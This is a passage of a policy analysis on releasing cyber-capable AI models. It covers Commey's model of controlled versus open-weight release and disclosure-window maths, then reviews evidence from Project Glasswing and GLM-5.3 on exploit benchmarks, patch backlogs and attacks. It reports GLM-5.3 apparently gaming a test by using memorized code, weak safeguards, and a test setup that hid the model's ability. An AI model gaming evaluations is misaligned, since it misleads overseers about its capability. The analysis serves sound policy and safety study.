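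Commey scores each policy with the formula from the first section: discounted benefits, minus discounted harm, minus a one-time charge for irreversible losses. Harm has two parts. Opportunistic misuse is a steady yearly amount, largest when the weights are public and have no safeguards. The other part depends on the capability gap between sophisticated adversaries and defenders, which, once both have the model, is

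gap = Δ₀ + q_S − (q_D + ηn)

Here Δ₀ is the gap before either side has the model, and q_S and q_D are what the model adds to each side. n measures how widely a policy reaches defenders, from 0.18 under control to 1 under open release, and η measures what their broad participation adds. If only the adversaries have the model, the bracketed term drops out and the gap is at its widest. Harm rises at an increasing rate as the adversaries' lead grows.

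### Who waits longer

Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate, λ, at which it acquires an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, theft at 0.25 a year and rivals' releases at 0.70 a year would give a combined rate of 0.95 a year.

Someone who gains access at time T and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of use, where ρ is the discount rate. Averaging over all the times at which access might arrive gives

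discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

| Group | Rate λ | Average wait | Access under restriction | Access if released today | Lost to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |

These are Commey's baseline rates, with the discount rate ρ at 0.35. Restriction reduces access for both groups, but more for defenders, which leaves adversaries ahead by 0.18 discounted years. Adversaries lead at any discount rate as long as their own rate is higher than the defenders', but the size of the lead depends on the discount rate. At 5%, adversaries would have 19.0 discounted years and defenders 18.7, out of a possible 20, which is a much smaller lead in relative terms.

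A policymaker may care more about a particular date. After one year of restriction, the chance of having a substitute is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Release raises both to 100%, so it adds 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. In Commey's baseline, the model is also slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With these weights, release still adds more for defenders at one year (0.47 against 0.43), but it adds more for adversaries at any date less than about seven months away.

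The ordering can also reverse, so that adversaries gain more from release than defenders do. In one of Commey's test cases, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, and after a year release has added 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because they get five times as much out of the model.

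### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

Opportunistic adversaries have almost no way to find a substitute, so open release gives them nearly the whole capability. Their misuse can outweigh all the effects shown in the access comparison. Commey reports a total score for each policy at his baseline. The breakdown below is calculated from his formulas and inputs, in the model's units of welfare.

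| Policy | Benefits | Harm from the capability gap | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.96 |

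Safeguarded release beats control by 0.35. It reduces the harm from the capability gap by 0.59, mainly because it reaches many more defenders, but it adds 0.60 in opportunistic misuse and 0.38 in irreversible loss. On security alone, control would therefore win by 0.39, even though control gives adversaries an access advantage. Release wins overall only because Commey credits it with 0.74 more in other benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. If those extra benefits were half as large, control would be slightly better.

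The last two rows show why removable safeguards can still be worth having. Without them, defenders face fewer obstacles and users benefit a little more, a combined gain of 0.39, but opportunistic misuse rises by 1.10.

### When open release overtakes control

Commey derives a threshold from a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to each side's capability. Let A be control's lead over open release if sophisticated adversaries never found a substitute. Let B be the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the first day. Under control they do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm anyway, so control's actual lead is

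A − B × λ/(λ + ρ)

Control's lead over open release shrinks as λ rises, because control prevents less. The lead reaches zero at λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = A/B. With invented values of 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, θ is 0.6. If ρ is 0.35, λ* is then 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years. Control is better than open release only if adversaries need longer than that on average.

No threshold exists if A is at least as large as B, or if A is zero or less. In the first case, opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so severe that control is better even if every sophisticated adversary already has a substitute. In the second, the benefits of openness justify release even if adversaries could never get the capability any other way. Anyone who argues for release because foreign governments will soon have the same model is assuming that A lies between zero and B. Evidence about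 foreign governments can't establish that assumption, because it is about misuse and benefits.

Commey also shows that the threshold usually falls as broad participation becomes more productive. Release becomes worthwhile at a slower rate of substitution if a thousand maintainers find and fix flaws that a selected few would miss, but not if they mostly duplicate one another's work.

### The odds of a head start

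A defender-first window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the race has no time limit. The bracket is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

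| Case | Deployment rate μ | Adversaries' rate λ | Window τ | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast defenders | 2.5 | 0.95 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Fast defenders | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
| Fast defenders | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 years | 0.72 |
| Slow defenders | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| Slow defenders | 0.5 | 4 | Unlimited | 0.11 |

Fast defenders need about five months on average to deploy, and a second year of exclusive access gains them almost nothing. Slow defenders need two years, while adversaries need three months to get a substitute, so no period of exclusive access is long enough to help slow defenders much. To improve their odds, a developer has to help them deploy faster or make substitutes harder to get.

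Public records offer a rough check on both rates. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of software flaws to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If fixes arrive at a constant rate, those medians imply a μ between 2.1 and 2.6, close to Commey's 2.5. But someone must first find the flaw, and users must then install the fix. If these steps stretch the average time from five months to eight, μ falls to 1.5 and the one-year chance falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Maintainers who receive reports in bulk do worse still, having fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports in the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared.

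Adversaries may also be quicker than Commey's baseline assumes. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models tend to match closed ones on security benchmarks about eight months later. One open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, developed working exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had received four months earlier. An average wait of eight months would put λ at 1.5 and the chance of a one-year head start at 0.61, while four months would put them at 3 and 0.45. These figures are approximate because, as Commey warns, the gap between release dates isn't the time an attacker needs. An attacker might steal the weights without waiting for a rival's release, or download the rival's model and then need time to get it working.

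The formula describes a single representative deployment. It leaves out fixes that don't work, recipients who leak the model, and people whom the early-access window never helps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to Mythos Preview, their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of excluded Chinese and Russian firms. A head start for those US firms doesn't help a company whose software they never examine.

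### What 2,048 settings show

Since nobody has measured most of the model's inputs, Commey varied 13 of them together. He spread 2,048 combinations evenly across ranges he had chosen and recorded which policy scored best for each combination. The right-hand column below compares results from the lowest and highest quarters of an input's range.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best | What changes the share |
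|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | Rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as broad participation in defence becomes more productive |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Does best when misuse is fairly high but broad defensive access is still valuable |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse becomes more severe |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | Falls from 11.4% to 2.2% as its extra irreversible loss grows |

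The design gives every combination equal weight, however plausible, so a 43.6% share doesn't mean that safeguarded release has a 43.6% chance of being right. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen. When Commey narrowed the ranges, control was best in 7.7% of settings, and when he widened them, it was best in 32.3%. Safeguarded weights still led narrowly with the wider ranges, at 33.4%.

The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. As adversaries find substitutes faster relative to defenders, control's share falls by about 12 percentage points, from 25.3% to 12.9%. The share falls by 25 points as the assumed benefits of openness grow, and changes by almost 36 points between the lowest and highest levels of misuse. In the model in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, whom withholding delays therefore affects the choice less than how much misuse release would enable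 and how much good it would do.

The defender-first window came first in 642 settings, but in 118 of them it led by less than 0.01 units, too little to recommend it over the runner-up. At the baseline, its best length was 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey imposed, so that figure isn't a recommendation either.

### Testing the assumptions

A constant rate means that an adversary who has searched for a year is no closer to success than one who started today. That may be reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but a rival laboratory training its own model makes steady progress and is unlikely to finish in the first week. If adversaries always needed exactly 1.05 years, rather than a random time with that average, fast defenders with a one-year window would get their head start 92% of the time instead of 70%. For slow defenders, the figure would hardly change,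 at 12%. Assuming a constant rate may therefore understate the value of a short window when adversaries have to build their own substitute.

Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a company such as Z.AI publishes strong weights, both groups get them on the same day. Suppose that such releases account for 0.5 of each group's yearly rate. Discounted access stays at 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, but the time during which only adversaries have a substitute falls from 0.45 to 0.29 discounted years. Control's score improves from −1.46 to −1.39, which doesn't change the baseline ranking. The access formula can therefore exaggerate the danger of restriction when most substitutes are public.

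In the baseline, weights are usable the moment they are published. This can be unrealistic for a small defender, since the recommended hardware for Kimi K3 is 64 accelerators. When Commey added delays of up to nine months before use, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders began using the weights before sophisticated adversaries did. Releasing weights to everyone at once can therefore favour those who already have the chips and staff to use them.

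Commey's numbers are illustrative, as he says, and he lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured. His most important guess is probably the order of the benefits. He always assigns the greatest benefit to minimally restricted weights and the least to control, and his simulation varies only the size of the differences. A reader who thinks hosted access already meets most people's needs could reject that order, and with it much of the case for release.

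### Lessons from disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have faced a similar choice for decades. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the vendor privately, but the vendor has little reason to hurry if the flaw will stay secret indefinitely. The usual compromise is to give the vendor 90 days to fix it and then publish.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets this deadline and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, and the public body does better by shortening the protected period so that the vendor releases the patch sooner. More time doesn't always produce a better patch.

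Defenders in Commey's model don't respond to a deadline in this way, because they deploy at the same rate however long the window lasts. If they did respond, a shorter window could be just as good. Six months would give fast defenders the same 0.70 chance as a year if the tighter deadline raised their rate from 2.5 to 3.5, cutting the average time to deploy from about five months to three and a half. A developer that extends the window whenever defenders fall behind may be slowing them down.

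Private disclosure also relied on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That is a yearly rate of roughly 0.06, about a sixteenth of the rate at which Commey's adversaries find a substitute model. At the lower rate, fast defenders with a one-year window would succeed about 90% of the time. Their odds would be much worse with a window for a model, so the success of disclosure deadlines is weak evidence of how well such a window would work.

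AI may also be weakening the old arrangement of keeping new flaws secret for an agreed period. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period had ended. Linux maintainers now want people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. This fits the earlier paper *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find unknown flaws. Secrecy protects little when the hacker would soon find the flaw anyway. For the same reason, Commey's threshold favours release when substitutes are easy to get.

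Researchers disagree about how quickly attackers act once a flaw is public. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to a first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no such recent fall in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, where the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from how each measure treats slow attacks. The first makes recent attacks look faster, because a flaw from 2018 has had years for a late exploit to appear, while one from 2026 has had only months. Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws listed within 90 days, which removes slow attacks from every year. Either way, attackers now often need only days, so defenders who have only published a patch by the end of a window may not have protected anyone.

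### A race with more steps for the defender

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled that race in *The Oracle's Gambit*. A laboratory first decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. A defender then has to find a flaw and build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better model raises that chance.

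Estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why the capability gap between attackers' and defenders' models matters more than the level they share. With Mythos Preview, a defender needs about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch for a single flaw, and an attacker needs about 7 to have an exploit ready. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender with Mythos Preview is faster on average, though the attacker still finishes first in many cases. Releasing Mythos Preview to both sides at once speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead on average.

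In the main calculation, the laboratory does best by giving defenders about 168 days of exclusive access to the model, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of cases for each of four successive model upgrades. Those estimates came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, and the 168 days depend on an assumed cost of delay. The results therefore support some early access much more strongly than they support any particular length.

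A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker can't get an equivalent model during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days. If the average wait were four months, the chance would be 75%. Landolt and colleagues' estimate of the window's value therefore applies only if the attacker finds no equivalent model, and Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how often that condition will hold.

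### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In the 2019 argument over GPT-2, both sides compared releasing the model to disclosing a software flaw. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and one of the students at Brown who had copied the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the comparison was misleading. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, whereas many harms from AI exploit habits that nobody can patch.

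Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. In Commey's terms, the deployment rate here is close to zero. If society needed ten years on average to adapt, a one-year window would have only a 6% chance of working against adversaries at his baseline rate. Nearly all the evidence on head starts comes from software, where they are most likely to succeed.

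Knowledge can also be far more useful for attack than for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing such a design would favour attackers even if defenders had no other way to obtain it.

Publication most helps people in the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Published weights extend this zone to people who couldn't afford to train a model. It includes Commey's opportunistic adversaries and many of the defenders he describes, which is why open release greatly helps both attack and defence.

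Attackers may not always benefit when both sides become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks that growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender once it is large enough. This makes sense for software with a fixed number of flaws, since defenders who search hard enough will eventually leave nothing to exploit. But programmers keep adding new flaws, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) emphasises. In its equations, doubling the speed of discovery eventually halves the number of hidden flaws, if discovery is the only way flaws leave the hidden pool. The number needing repair each year then returns to the number that programmers introduce. Defenders end up safer, provided they can get through the temporary surge of repairs.

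Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about which substitutes should count. His rate for adversaries includes releases by rival developers, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the chance that someone else will publish the same thing and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose 0.70 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 comes from rivals' releases and 0.25 from theft and other routes. Under the earlier example's threshold of 0.525, a developer acting alone faces a rate of 0.95 and should publish. If all developers could agree to hold back, the rate would be 0.25 and control would be better for society.

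## What defenders did with their head start

In 2026, two developers each let selected defenders use a powerful hacking model before releasing it more widely. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software. In August, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while chosen security partners worked with it. These releases are the best available evidence on whether giving defenders early access protects anyone, though many of the figures come from companies that sell the models.

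### From finding flaws to fixing them

The Glasswing partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

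Later totals are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that a survey of some of the partners put the number of verified flaws they found between April and July at 129,000 or more. The figure doesn't show how many of those flaws they fixed.

Anthropic's work on open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a count for each step. Claude models flag possible flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to the software's maintainers. It also sends some maintainers unchecked findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the numbers of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

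| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

In the 23 weeks between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. The number of reports without a patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports are mistaken, so the real backlog is smaller. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without their review.

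Claude also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Garrity, who has become Glasswing's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual findings, marks only 217 as fixed. Garrity compares this with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair to maintainers because they had heard about only 5,087 of them. As a share of those 5,087, the fixes come to 4% by the ledger and 12% by Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity tried to reconcile the two records in September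 but couldn't.

A patch protects people only after they install it. Anthropic warns that maintainers' patches may not be widely installed, and its dashboard doesn't show how many installations there have been. Firefox usually updates itself, so most of Mozilla's fixes probably reached users soon after release. Owners of industrial equipment may take much longer to install a patch, because updating can mean stopping the machine.

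Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, similarly objected to the May figures because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did more to stop attackers from exploiting flaws than from finding them.

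### Where repairs get stuck

Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check reports and design patches. Several maintainers told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only bugs already patched, which would tend to be the easier ones.

Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so these companies could make useful repairs without exclusive access, as long as they had staff with the authority to change the software.

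Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting patches installed. But in October it launched a scanning service for open-source projects that VulnCheck thinks leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, rated six as minor flaws and hadn't yet judged the other nine.

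The US government has tried to ease the bottleneck with a clearing house called Gold Eagle. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it is meant to coordinate the checking, disclosure and repair of flaws that AI finds. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it launched in July under the Treasury, with help from the Pentagon and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

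According to Cybersecurity Dive, if several companies report flaws to one place, Gold Eagle could tell developers which to patch first. It could also advise operators of specialised industrial systems on other ways to reduce the risk when they can't install a patch, and publicise patches that users have written for software its makers no longer support.

All of this depends on companies sharing what they find, and GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* identifies trust as the main obstacle. A company that reports an unpatched flaw tells the government, and perhaps its competitors, how to break into its products. Gold Eagle also came three months after Glasswing began, when maintainers were already behind.

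An article in Lawfare argues that governments should put more effort into this kind of work and less into keeping models from bad actors, which it calls an "unwinnable battle". The Glasswing figures support putting more effort into this work, but they don't show that withholding the model was useless, because even slow repairs help more when attackers lack the same tool.

### GLM-5.3 catches up

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it to find software flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It then published all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their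 strongest hacking models.

Five organisations have published results, and each has a stake in them. Three used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model submits code, and the test runs that code to measure how much control it gains. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, and gets all 16 if it can run arbitrary code.

Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each flaw and combined what it achieved, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3*. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the model scored 54.4% this way, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the number of working exploits in Anthropic's own test. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers the results from Japan's AI safety institute and CAISI. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated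 its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | ExploitBench, three tries | 54% | Mythos 5: 78% | Sells GLM-5.3 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three tries | About 61% | Mythos Preview: 57% in CAISI's earlier browser-engine test | US agency judging a Chinese rival |
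| Anthropic | Working browser exploits | 50 in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 in 410 | Sells rival hosted models |
| Japan's AI safety institute | ExploitBench, one try | 52% | Claude Opus 4.8: 33% | Government body with no model to sell |
| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once | Its best result for an open-weight model | Anthropic uses its test |

Anthropic had reasons to stress the danger, since GLM-5.3 competes with its products and a dangerous rival makes Glasswing look necessary. But the Japanese institute, which had the least at stake, got a score close to Z.AI's with fewer tries, and CAISI's score was higher. In Anthropic's test, the six-exploit gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

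The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in the software that passes tasks to the model, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can mean only that the tester set up the test badly, and an attacker who has the weights can keep adjusting the settings.

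These scores don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary person's browser. ExploitBench runs V8 alone, without Chrome's other protections, and uses old flaws that may have been described in the model's training data. Irregular found signs of a related problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used memorized code.

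Mythos Preview may also remain better at the hardest step, which is using a flaw to run any code. In Anthropic's account of ExploitBench, it did this with 21 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 did it with seven in the Japanese test. The true difference is probably smaller, because the Mythos Preview figure combines two versions of the test and GLM-5.3 had a single try.

### How long the head start lasted

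If Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement, Glasswing's first partners had 143 days before anyone could download a comparable model. That is just under five months, within the lag of four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier open models.

Defenders had a shorter head start over some attackers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks of Mythos Preview, and an attacker who could get round OpenAI's safeguards did not need to wait for GLM-5.3. A spy agency might also have secretly stolen a model or built its own.

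Defenders also kept part of their lead after August, because Anthropic had newer models to offer them. Z.AI's own figures showed GLM-5.3 still well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

For many open-source projects, 143 days was not long enough. Anthropic normally gives maintainers up to 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so only those told of a flaw by 30 May had the full 90 days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Its dashboard showed 421 patches in total in early September, so even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 26% of those flaws by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3.

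A longer wait would have helped only slightly at that pace. The window favoured in Landolt and colleagues' model was about 168 days, 25 more than defenders got. At 23 patches a week, those extra days would have produced about 80 more patches in Anthropic's open-source programme. At the same rate, Z.AI's two-week delay allowed time for about 45. The partners who own their code may have used the time much better, but the public figures don't allow the same calculation for them.

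### What open weights gave defenders

Z.AI has its own evidence that GLM-5.3 helps defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that researchers from two Chinese universities and several security firms took part, and that the flaws affected Android, Windows and macOS.

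The total is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies may not count flaws the same way, and the counting rule can change the total a lot. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), AI agents caused 759 crashes in the research behind CyberGym, another hacking test, but people who examined the crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

Z.AI and its partners had found the 2,436 flaws by the time of the announcement, when nobody else could download the model. The figure is therefore evidence for giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did, rather than for releasing open weights. It also suggests that companies outside America can run such a programme, and that Chinese firms left out of Glasswing had another way to get help.

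Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is better evidence for open weights. Hosted models refused much of the investigators' work, which involved going through records of the attack. Such records contain the intruder's commands, so a filter can easily flag an investigator as an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept details of the compromised systems within the company.

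Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it benefits from a story in which one helped investigate the attack. Its account is still plausible, because GLM-5.2 was capable enough for the work. CAISI judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, only weeks before the attack. If Z.AI had offered it only as a hosted service, the investigators would have had to use an older open model or persuade a provider to make an exception.

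Vetted access could solve the same problem if defenders have it before an emergency. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, and the basic one covers incident response. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards at that level blocked 46 of 50 tasks, while those at the next level blocked none. The tasks involved carrying out attacks, so the result doesn't show how the basic level would treat someone reading the records of an attack. A company in Hugging Face's position would want to find that out before an emergency.

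### Attacks since the releases

Security researchers expected open models to make crime easier well before GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had made advanced hacking much cheaper. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use such a model to manage teams of hacking agents with no company watching.

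The public record of actual attacks is thin, and it depends heavily on who is able to see them.

| Where the model ran | Attacks on record | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | The developer and the victim |
| Hosted | Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity up to March 2026 | The host, which can read the requests |
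| Open weights | Attackers ran open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked, according to reports cited by Japan's institute | Investigators, if the attackers leave traces |
| GLM-5.3 in particular | No serious attack publicly attributed to it by 6 October | Investigators, if they can identify the model |

The last row comes from Lambert, the Olmo researcher, whom Blanco cites. He uses the absence of attacks to argue against banning open models. The weights had then been public for about 39 days, which is little time to notice a break-in and trace it to a particular model. If that takes six months on average, at a constant rate, an attack on the first day would have had only about a one in five chance of being noticed and traced by 6 October.

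The table also doesn't show that hosted models cause more crime than open ones, since only a host can watch its users.

Garrity of VulnCheck counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that have an entry in the standard public catalogue, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The Hacker News names the affected programs as Ghost, which people use to publish websites, and Rejetto HTTP File Server. Garrity thinks the low number makes the warnings about Mythos Preview look exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, with maintainers fixing flaws and users installing the patches before attackers learned of them.

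Telling these explanations apart requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to nobody. The closest available comparison is Mosk's finding that disclosures of flaws rose faster at the US firms with early access than at excluded Chinese and Russian firms. This is good evidence that access speeds up discovery, but it doesn't measure break-ins, and the two groups of firms differ in many other ways.

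A patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, so we can roughly estimate the benefit of patching from how often different people find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%. At that rate, someone else would have found about 24 of the 421 flaws patched by early September if they had gone unpatched for a year. But VulnCheck counted more than 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's ledger, or about 22%, which would raise the estimate to around 93. Some of those duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats, and many of the other finders were probably trying to help. Researchers could narrow the range by running GLM-5.3 on the unpatched versions of the same software and counting how many of the 421 flaws it finds.

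## What access is worth in money

Most people use a new model to write software, summarise documents or look things up, and never to attack or defend a computer system. An account of a release has to weigh the value of this ordinary work against the risks. Economists can measure that value in several ways, which often give very different numbers for the same access.

### Four measures of one gain

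Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 a year for a hosted model and would pay up to $15,000 rather than lose it. A developer then publishes the weights of a model that does the same work, and another company offers it hosted for $2,000 a year. These figures are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | For the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price saving | The fall in what a user pays for the same work | $8,000 a year |
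| User surplus | The most a user would pay, less what the user does pay | Rises from $5,000 to $13,000 a year |
| New products | What users gain from things that didn't exist before | $3,000 a year from a contract checker the firm builds with the model |
| Replacement cost | What it would cost to recreate the model | $100 million, if the firm trained its own |

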